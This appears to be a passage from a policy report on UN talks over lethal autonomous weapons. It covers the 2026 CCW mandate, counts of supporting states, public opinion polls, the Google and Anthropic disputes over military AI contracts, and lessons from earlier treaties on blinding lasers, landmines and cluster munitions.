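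In UN practice, "elaborate" can mean drafting a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and five years later the committee's work became a binding treaty. But that mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's specifies only an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Russia therefore gave up little by accepting "elaborate" once the word "protocol" was gone.

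The mandate requires states to meet and work on a text, but not to finish it, include any prohibition, or make the result binding. Nakamitsu said that the possibility of a binding instrument is "still open". It is, but the Group would first have to agree on a text and recommend making it binding, and the CCW's parties would then have to adopt it. A single state could block any of these steps. Even if adopted, the protocol would apply only to states that chose to join it.

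The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, expects the work to clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. This would preserve the two-tier approach. However, delegates removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate in the final hours, so a government that wants a text with neither can point out that states never promised to include them.

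Nakamitsu asked governments to begin the following Monday. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that she also described the result as a glass half full or half empty. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, accused states of pushing the problem "down the road for two more years".

### Counting supporters

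Campaigners and journalists published very different figures for support for a treaty in 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries that favoured a binding instrument. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. In November, news reports put the number seeking binding rules at about 100 or at more than 100.

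These figures can all be accurate because they measure different commitments. A government can favour a treaty in principle without wanting to start negotiating now, or without accepting the Group's text as the starting point. The figure of 130 also includes countries that are outside the CCW and so have no say in its decisions. The most relevant figure for the CCW is the 70 parties ready to negotiate, which would be enough to win a vote if the CCW held one.

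Some of the 70 have large arms industries. A working paper submitted to the United Nations (2025) on behalf of 44 states ready to negotiate lists France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, as well as Pakistan. The dispute is therefore not between countries that make weapons and countries that don't.

The General Assembly's votes are larger because it has 193 members and asked for less.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
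|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | A meeting on the subject in New York |
| Full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument |

The 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch, and the 2025 figures come from the official summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The quoted words are from UN General Assembly resolution 80/57. The 2026 vote isn't strictly comparable with the other two because it took place in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The full Assembly votes again on the texts its committee approves, and attendance can differ.

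Support barely changed over three years, even as the requests became more demanding, but opposition grew. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States and Israel joined them in 2025 and again in 2026. China abstained in both those years, and Türkiye and Poland abstained in 2025. India and Ukraine are not listed as opposing or abstaining that year, so each either voted in favour or did not vote.

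A vote in New York commits a government to very little, since it creates no duty to negotiate or change any weapon. But it shows how large the majority is, which a meeting in Geneva can't do. After the October vote, no delegation could plausibly claim that states were evenly divided about whether to negotiate.

### A treaty outside the CCW

The CCW has a procedure for bypassing a blocked conference. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who must call a negotiating conference if a majority of parties agree. Stop Killer Robots says 65 would have to agree. All states could attend, including those outside the CCW. Panama's delegate mentioned the option in September.

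The 70 parties that support negotiations are formally enough to call a conference. But Article 8 also provides that the conference must adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would probably argue that it could still veto a protocol at that later stage. Some of the 70 might also hesitate to use a procedure that others would regard as hostile.

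States could instead negotiate through the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, or hold their own conference, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In November, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare such a "parallel process". Human Rights Watch considers the General Assembly more inclusive than the CCW and better able to discuss policing and human rights. In a 2025 speech, published as ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric encouraged states to start negotiations in the UN, the CCW or "other settings".

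Russia, India and South Korea oppose moving the subject elsewhere, and so do some governments that are more favorable to new rules. Singapore's delegate made the best case for staying. The delegate agreed that many would see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but argued that a premature one would fall short of that standard because it could hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

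This is correct about the weapons of Russia, the United States, Israel and China, because a treaty they had not joined would not put a time limit on any of their drones. It could also put a member at a disadvantage in a war against a non-member. The member's commander would have to give up the six-hour search while her enemy continued to use it.

But a treaty could be useful without binding every state. Members would have to limit their own weapons, and they could agree not to export autonomous weapons or important components to buyers that refuse the limits. They could also settle what human control requires without needing wording that Russia will accept. If France, Germany, Italy and Sweden took part, the treaty would cover a substantial share of the world's arms production.

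It is far from certain that the 76 supporters, let alone the states behind the 163 votes, would back a conference held outside the CCW. The joint statement of the 44 called for negotiations "within the CCW", according to a companion paper submitted to the United Nations (2025). In September Germany's delegate called the CCW "the right place" for the subject, and Italy's considered it the appropriate forum. A survey asking governments whether they would join a treaty without the United States and Russia would be more informative than any of the existing counts.

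The possibility of an outside treaty also affects bargaining inside the CCW. Before the 2021 review conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) asked states to negotiate elsewhere if the CCW could not agree to begin negotiations. The conference did not agree, and five years later no negotiations had begun outside the CCW, although the General Assembly had taken up the subject. Russia and the United States could reasonably conclude that their opponents would keep working through the CCW.

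Supporters could make the alternative more credible by drafting a treaty over the next two years and finding out who would sign it, while still taking part in the Group's work. They would spend some money and lose some goodwill, but they would have a draft ready if the Group fails in 2028. Russia might not change its vote, because it may prefer a treaty it can ignore to a protocol it has to help write, unless staying outside the treaty would lose it allies, customers or suppliers.

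## What public opinion, campaigns and companies have changed

Russia, the United States and Israel vote against negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Yet most people in each country opposed the weapons in late 2020, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. There is good evidence that this opposition is weaker than it looks, and also that governments can safely ignore it.

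### What people say when asked

Ipsos, a French market research company, has asked people in many countries three times whether they support or oppose the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. In January 2017, 56% were opposed. In December 2018, 61% were opposed and 22% in favour across 26 countries, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). Opposition was again 61% in the winter of 2020–21, when the company interviewed 20,505 adults in 28 countries for its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

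In that last round, 76% of respondents in Sweden and 73% in Turkey were opposed, while 56% in India were in favour. The Turkish and Indian samples were more urban, better educated or richer than the general population, so their results reflect the views of the better-connected part of each country.

Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike today's drones, attack without human intervention. The description is accurate, but it gives no reason why an army might want such a weapon.

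More recent answers are less hostile. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". People in every country rated this last use lowest, but Britain was the only country where its average rating, 3.89, fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 (given as 3.5 in one place in the paper). Average ratings in the other eight countries were neutral or leaned slightly towards appropriate.

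The wording probably explains part of the difference from the older surveys. A "defense system" that destroys "enemy units" sounds protective and accurate, whereas people who answered the earlier question may have imagined an uncontrolled machine among civilians. Five years of news about drones may also have changed some people's opinions. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask the same public both questions.

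Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated its military uses 0.45 points higher on average, after allowing for their other views. Hawkish views on foreign policy were the next strongest predictor of support. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions gave lower ratings to the fully autonomous weapon, but not to military AI as a whole. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

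Americans are much more united about human approval. In March 2026, 73% of respondents told Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, that military policy should require a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill a target. About 13% disagreed. Such a rule would be stricter than anything the Group adopted in Geneva. It would stop a ship's AI-powered gun from firing by itself at a crewed aircraft, which the Pentagon's directive allows. The pollsters did not mention that drawback, and support might fall if they did.

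### When the weapon errs less often

Survey experiments can measure how information affects support for autonomous weapons by giving randomly assigned groups different facts and comparing their answers. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran one with a convenience sample of Americans for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Among those given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher in groups told that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

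Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested how public support for an autonomous weapon changes when it makes fewer mistakes. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and participants chose whether to send a drone with a remote pilot or one that selects its own targets. Some groups first read figures, supposedly from earlier operations, on how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents.

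Only 7% chose the autonomous drone when given no figures. The researchers report the figures' effect as odds ratios, where the odds are the share choosing the autonomous drone divided by the share choosing the piloted one. With 7% as the baseline, those ratios imply roughly the following shares.

| What people read about mistakes | Odds compared with the row above | Implied share choosing the autonomous drone |
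|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Both drones make equally many | 2.0 times | about 13% |
| The piloted drone makes slightly more | 10.2 times | about 61% |
| The piloted drone makes many more | 1.2 times | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy turned a small minority into a majority. A large advantage added little more, and the difference was too small to be statistically significant. About a third of participants would still have sent the pilot.

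Part of the initial aversion came from a belief that autonomous drones make more errors. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans to guess the error rates, the average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who thought the two were equally accurate still tended to prefer the piloted drone. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, similarly suggest that public attitudes may reflect doubts about the weapons' effectiveness as much as moral objections.

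Diplomats spent weeks on responsibility for wrongful strikes, but the issue made little difference to people's choice of drone. One group read that officers would answer for unlawful deaths, and they were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a separate survey, 57% of people thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for that drone's mistakes, but this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred.

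The participants received the error rates as established facts, which greatly limits what these results show. In a real war, the army that wants the weapon would supply the figures, and outsiders could seldom check them. The imaginary commander also had a working radio link, so the experiment doesn't cover the case that matters most to armies in Ukraine, in which jamming may rule out using a remote pilot.

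Americans don't seem to be unusual. The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary of the results, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report that information about errors had similar effects in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Overall support was higher in China.

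### When a rival has the weapon

In 2025 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether their country should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% were opposed and 39% in favour. When Gallup asked what the country should do if other nations developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%.

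Gallup's partner in this research was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt to strengthen America's position in technological competition. But surveys by others have found similar results. In an older survey by Brookings, a Washington think tank, support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were already doing so. *AI on the Battlefield?*, based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, found that people who perceived competition from other countries were more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons.

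The second Gallup question is the realistic one for a government, because officials can nearly always say that a rival is working on the weapon, and they are often right. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that the answers resemble how American defence officials already describe competition with China.

But neither question offered a way to restrain the rival too. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey published in August, found that majorities in both parties favoured an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. A voter can, without contradiction, want her army to keep up with China, a treaty that would make this unnecessary, and a human to approve each killing in the meantime. Together, the polls suggest that voters hold roughly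 this combination of views, which is better for a treaty's supporters than the Gallup headline implies but not as good as the 61% figure implies.

### Whether polls show the public conscience

Campaigners use these surveys both politically and in a legal argument based on the Martens clause, under which custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no treaty does. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed the original version at the 1899 Hague peace conference, when governments could not agree on the status of civilians who resist an occupying army.

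Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. A cautious reading is that it only confirms that customary law still applies where a treaty has no rule. A stronger reading is that it helps judges interpret unclear rules. The boldest is that a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends the public conscience. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with fast-changing military technology, but did not conclude from it that every use of nuclear weapons is unlawful.

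In 2012, Human Rights Watch argued against autonomous weapons by invoking the Martens Clause, which appeals to the dictates of public conscience. The political scientist Charli Carpenter then surveyed Americans to see whether they felt the revulsion that Human Rights Watch claimed, and about 55% opposed the weapons. After a later experiment, Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the clause, because opinion depended so much on context.

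Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that Horowitz had told people about the weapons' possible benefits but not that they might malfunction or kill civilians. More fundamentally, she thought he had measured when people will set their conscience aside. Some people will accept torture if told that a bomb is ticking and that torture works, but this doesn't show that they have no moral objection to it. She preferred to ask people neutrally what they think and let them explain why. In her own survey, most supporters of the weapons wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons.

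Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that he had not claimed to measure conscience. He said he had left out conditions in which the weapons performed worse, because he expected those conditions only to increase the opposition Carpenter had already shown. He also doubted that a neutral question reveals settled beliefs, since most people have hardly thought about the subject and will form their views from what politicians and campaigners tell them.

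Carpenter's distinction between conscience and convenience is sound, and it is a strong objection to an experiment about protecting one's own troops. It is a weaker objection to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, whose participants changed their minds when they read that the autonomous drone would mistake fewer civilians for insurgents. Their reason was humanitarian, so if the public conscience dictates anything to them, it is to use whichever drone kills fewer civilians.

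In the 2020–21 Ipsos survey, 66% of opponents said that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Opponents made up 61% of respondents, so about 40% of everyone asked held this more principled objection. That is a large group but not a majority, and a government lawyer could easily argue that it falls short of a dictate. The surveys are better evidence that a treaty would be popular than that the weapons are already illegal.

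### A slogan about killing and rules about scope

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Critics accused them of choosing the name to frighten people. Carpenter tested whether the label mattered by using "killer robots" in some versions of her questionnaire and "fully autonomous weapons" in others, and reported on Duck of Minerva that it had little effect. Serving members of the armed forces, who presumably understood the label, were more opposed than civilians. *Survey widespread opposition killer robots* (2013) reports that 73% of them disapproved, although a general survey includes few service members.

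The name "killer robots" is useful mainly for publicity, since few journalists would write about constraints on target profiles. It also expresses a moral principle anyone can understand, that a machine should not decide to kill a person.

This line fits badly with most of what diplomats negotiate, because a weapon limited to a short search can still kill someone. Limits on area and duration are meant to reduce mistakes, and they do little to mobilise the public. The campaign's policy has two tiers and includes such limits, but its slogan covers only the tier of prohibitions. A supporter who joined because of the slogan might reasonably see a treaty full of time limits as a betrayal.

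The slogan also lets governments condemn killer robots while defining them as machines that nobody has built, as Britain did in 2017. It would have been much harder for governments to support a campaign against "weapons that search too widely for too long" without giving anything up, but such a campaign would probably have attracted far fewer people.

Campaigners sometimes say instead that the weapons reduce people to data points. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) connects this warning with research on how such technologies dehumanise their targets. The warning may be a good moral argument, but Americans do not seem to think in these terms. When Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked people to compare the two drones, 71% saw no difference between them in respect for human dignity, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer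 program to do the killing.

They advise campaigners to combine the moral argument with warnings about accidents. The warnings persuade more people now, but could stop working if the machines improve. The warnings also fit the negotiations better, because people who worry about mistakes have a reason to care about an off switch. A campaign that wants both tiers of a treaty needs both arguments.

### Appeals from the Vatican and from engineers

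In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV criticised political and military leaders who avoid responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines. He called this a betrayal of the humanist principles on which civilisation depends. His argument doesn't depend on how many people share it. The Holy See is also a party to the CCW and, like any other party, can block rules there by withholding its agreement, but it cannot use that power to get rules adopted.

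Engineers' influence is more practical, because armies need their work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found overwhelming opposition to colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but much less to their working on military logistics. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their employers not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They wrote in support of Anthropic, a competitor that was about to lose its business with the American government over the same two uses.

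### Google gives up a contract, and later its pledge

Employee protests pushed Google to end its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program started in 2017 that used machine learning to find objects such as vehicles and people in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. In 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people.

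Campaigners saw this as progress, and Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* mentions the pledge alongside its call for a treaty. The pledge changed what Google sold, and the protest removed Google as a supplier, but the project continued because the Pentagon gave the work to other companies. Palantir's Maven Smart System reportedly ranked targets in the 2026 attacks on Iran.

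On 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise, Google published new principles without the list of things it would not build. In an accompanying post, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law. These are reasonable standards, but they do not rule out any particular weapon.

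Google broke no law by dropping its pledge, because a company's pledge is a policy its managers can revise. Such a pledge works as long as the company can't easily replace the employees who want it and doesn't need the customers who dislike it. By 2025 military contracts had become more attractive and Google's rivals were competing for them.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had worked for the Pentagon under terms that restricted certain uses. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo also "apparently removed" a requirement for human judgement over autonomous weapons, though the directive containing that requirement was still current policy in late March.

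Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its models, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons with no human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He accepted that the weapons might one day be vital for national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help with research on making them reliable. His position was therefore closer to a call for a moratorium than to the campaigners' moral objection, and better test results could in principle change it.

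According to The Nation (2026), senior Pentagon officials said that they had no intention of using AI for domestic surveillance and that unmanned weapons would always remain under human oversight. But they objected to a supplier setting the rules. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said: "We won't have any BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties."

This argument has some merit. Amodei, unlike a president who misuses a weapon, cannot be voted out, and an officer in the middle of an operation does not want to find that her software supplier objects to it. But companies routinely choose their customers and set conditions, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. The government went further when President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company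 a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and Anthropic sued.

On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and a designation, finding that the government had likely broken the law by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to sell to other agencies. Both were provisional, and because they concerned how a government may treat a supplier, neither could settle whether a machine may choose a target.

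Other laboratories accepted looser terms. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement that let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This resembles Anthropic's condition but may forbid very little, because no American law requires a human to approve each strike and the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate" judgement. If the department relaxed its policy, it would also weaken the contract's restriction.

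OpenAI also said that its models would run only on remote servers, never on the weapons. This is a stronger limit, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot connect to a server. It would not stop a model on a server from choosing targets for drones that still have a link.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, had reportedly agreed to any lawful use before the dispute came to a head. In April The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly stated that the models were not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto the government's decisions. Almost eight years after deciding to give up Maven, Google had accepted terms close to those that Anthropic refused.

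Even Anthropic's stricter condition has a limited reach. Drones in Ukraine use small, specialised onboard programs to recognise vehicles, and many companies can write such programs. A large language model is more likely to sort intelligence and propose targets, which Anthropic's condition on weapons allows as long as people remain involved. No single company's terms could set a boundary or time limit for a whole arsenal. But a company can use its terms to deny an army the best available model for a while, and this has happened in a country whose position no UN resolution has been able to change.

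Americans mostly sympathised with the company, but the government went ahead anyway. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll commissioned by a technology policy think tank on 25 February. In it, 67% said that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even when the government disagrees, and 53% said that companies should have the right to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 42% of voters would let the company decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and 17% thought that the military should be able to use any important American technology.

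### Why disapproval rarely decides votes or budgets

Public opinion alone does not determine policy. About three quarters of people surveyed in both Sweden and Türkiye opposed the weapons, but Sweden is ready to negotiate a treaty, while Türkiye abstained in the General Assembly in 2025. Opinion and policy do match in India, where most people surveyed supported the weapons and the government is cautious about a treaty, but the country's disputed borders could explain both.

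The main reason is that hardly anyone votes on autonomous weapons. A person can tell a pollster that she strongly opposes them and then choose a candidate because of rents or taxes. Horowitz points out that the weapons are not a hot-button issue in the United States, and that many poll answers may be what political scientists call non-attitudes, opinions people form on the spot when asked. And since Republican and Democratic voters largely agree in favoring a treaty, neither party gains much by campaigning on it.

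Legislators also cannot easily vote against autonomous weapons alone. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, which covers boats and aircraft that steer themselves as well as anything that might choose a target. The difference between the two may be one software setting. A member of Congress who voted to cut the whole sum would also be voting against unmanned supply boats. Her opponent would say that she had left the country defenceless against China, and judging by Gallup's figures, that attack would be effective.

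So far, American law on autonomous weapons mostly requires the Pentagon to send Congress reports and notices. In March 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would prohibit the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, though the defence secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances. The ban roughly matches what 73% of Americans say they want, but the waiver would apply in the kind of emergency in which an army would most want to use these weapons.

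The European Union's AI Act, whose first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments kept defence out because they regard it as a national responsibility. Since 2021, however, EU rules have barred the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, from financing lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control. Member states can still pay for such weapons from their own budgets.

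## What earlier weapon treaties show about the three arenas

Public disapproval has occasionally led to weapons law. Between 1995 and 2008, states banned blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and most cluster munitions. Before banning mines, they tried technical limits much like those now proposed for autonomous weapons.

| Treaty | Where states made it | What makes a weapon unlawful | China, Russia and the United States |
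|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol IV, 1995 | In the CCW | Its makers designed it to blind people permanently | All joined |
| Amended Protocol II, 1996 | In the CCW | It is a mine that fails technical standards | All joined |
| Ottawa treaty, 1997 | Outside the CCW | It is a mine designed for a person to set off | None joined |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Outside the CCW | It scatters explosive submunitions and fails any of five criteria | None joined |

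Each of the three powers could have blocked a CCW protocol it disliked, so their membership may only mean that the rules required them to give up little. The last column may therefore be weaker evidence for staying in the CCW than it appears.

### A ban on lasers built to blind

Soldiers use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disrupt enemy sensors. By the early 1990s several countries were also developing lasers that could permanently blind people from far away, and in 1995 the Chinese state company Norinco was advertising one. Sweden and Switzerland had taken up the idea of a ban in 1986. The ICRC then held four meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. It put more effort into persuading officials than into rousing the public.

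The United States resisted a ban on blinding laser weapons until very late. In January 1995 its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The United States accepted Protocol IV nine months later.

The wording explains much of this change. France and Germany had wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, but the narrower British and American position, which outlawed only weapons made for it, prevailed. Protocol IV bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, whether or not they have other uses in combat. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses, but not a gunner looking through a telescopic sight. The loss of sight must be irreversible and leave vision worse than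 20/200, the level at which a person must stand 20 feet from something most people can read at 200. Armies may still aim lasers at optical equipment, even if they blind somebody by doing so.

The major powers therefore kept the lasers they were using. They also gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, since a soldier who can see an enemy clearly can usually shoot him instead. A cheap laser could easily have blinded their own troops, and each blinded veteran would have needed care for decades. Few armies had built plans or budgets around the weapon. All of this probably helped, but the narrow wording mattered most for the United States because it answered Matheson's objection.

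The same approach would work badly for autonomous weapons. Armies had little need to blind people, but many badly want weapons that can find targets without a radio link, so they would lose a lot under a ban on weapons designed for that purpose. They would readily accept a ban on something they do not want, such as the uncontrollable machine in China's 2022 working paper, but it would change very little.

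### Technical limits on mines

By the early 1990s, mines left over from wars in countries such as Cambodia and Angola were maiming large numbers of villagers. Field hospitals counted the injured, and campaigners published photographs of them. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments in the CCW responded with the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II.

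This protocol's specifications are exact enough for an engineer to build a mine to them. Deminers had trouble finding mines made almost entirely of plastic, so every anti-personnel mine must now give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron in one piece. The protocol also sets exact limits on how many mines may outlast 30 and 120 days.

Soldiers may hand-lay longer-lived mines only inside a fenced and guarded perimeter, and must clear them before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces take over responsibility. For mines that throw fragments in one direction, the protocol waives the perimeter requirement for up to 72 hours, provided the unit that placed them stays nearby and keeps civilians out.

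These limits cover area and duration, two parts of a defined scope, but not the target profile. Either a soldier or a child can set off a mine before it self-destructs after 30 days. The protocol also let governments postpone the detection and self-destruction standards by up to nine years for their older mines, which had caused the crisis.

Campaigners rejected this as inadequate. They also disliked the definition of an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off, because a manufacturer could claim that its mine had another main purpose. Austria later stated for the record that "primarily" served only to exclude anti-vehicle mines with anti-tampering devices, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. In 2026, Ireland's delegate had the same worry as the campaigners about adding a reference to design to paragraph 25.

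### The Ottawa ban, and five countries that left

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Only governments that supported this aim had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States joined the final negotiations and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but did not get them and did not sign.

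The Ottawa treaty dropped the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine and stated the exception for anti-vehicle mines openly. Members may not use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, with or without a timer. This ban made breaches easier to spot. Under Amended Protocol II, someone who finds a working mine has to ask when soldiers laid it and whether it was ever fenced to tell whether it breaks the rules. Under the Ottawa treaty, any anti-personnel mine in a member's arsenal is a violation once the deadline for destroying stocks has passed, except for a small number kept for training deminers.

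By November 2026 the treaty had 162 members, and 94 of them had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). But the treaty had also had its first withdrawals. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025, all citing the threat from Russia.

Lithuania explained its decision in a notice published as the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It wanted mines to slow an invading army and wear down its soldiers. It also argued that treaty membership gave no protection, since Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine, which was a member. Latvia, which had destroyed its last stocks in 2010, claimed in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that no alternative could replace what mines add to its other weapons. Finland wrote in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025) that it had to prepare for long, large-scale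 warfare and wanted to have mines again.

Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland intends to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's order alone would equal more than a quarter of all the mines members have destroyed.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a member at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, as recorded in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025). Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, including some delivered by drone. The wartime rule keeps governments bound by the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it also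 gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave before war begins.

The technical limits then became useful again. Lithuania is still bound by Amended Protocol II and has promised to fence its minefields, post warning signs and have soldiers watch them. The United Nations listed 106 parties to that protocol in July 2025, including several large military powers that never joined the Ottawa ban. The 1996 rules were too weak to end the crisis, as campaigners said, but they still apply to some armies that reject or abandon a ban.

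A government in danger may still join a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Lebanon joined in May 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict, after refusing for years because of its security situation. Unlike Lithuania, which was considering laying mines, Lebanon had long experience of clearing them. It had never produced or exported anti-personnel mines, and at least 15 square kilometres of its land were contaminated with them.

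### An exemption for weapons that find their own targets

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. These hit everything over a wide area, and those that fail to explode remain on the ground and can go off later, like mines. After Israel fired huge numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in 2006 and states in the CCW failed to agree on negotiations, Norway started a separate process to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", a phrase repeated in the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008).

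Governments could join on that basis without agreeing which cluster munitions caused unacceptable harm. The January 2008 draft began with a broad definition and left a blank space for possible exemptions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to explain why it should be exempt.

Several governments hoped to keep submunitions with self-destruct fuses. Tests of the best-known type, the M85, suggested that only about 1% would fail. Norwegian researchers and a British bomb-disposal expert studied M85s that Israel had fired into Lebanon and put the failure rate at around 10%. Their findings, published in 2007, badly damaged the case for an exemption based on self-destruction alone. Britain came to the Dublin conference in May 2008 hoping to keep the M85 and another type, but had given up both by the end.

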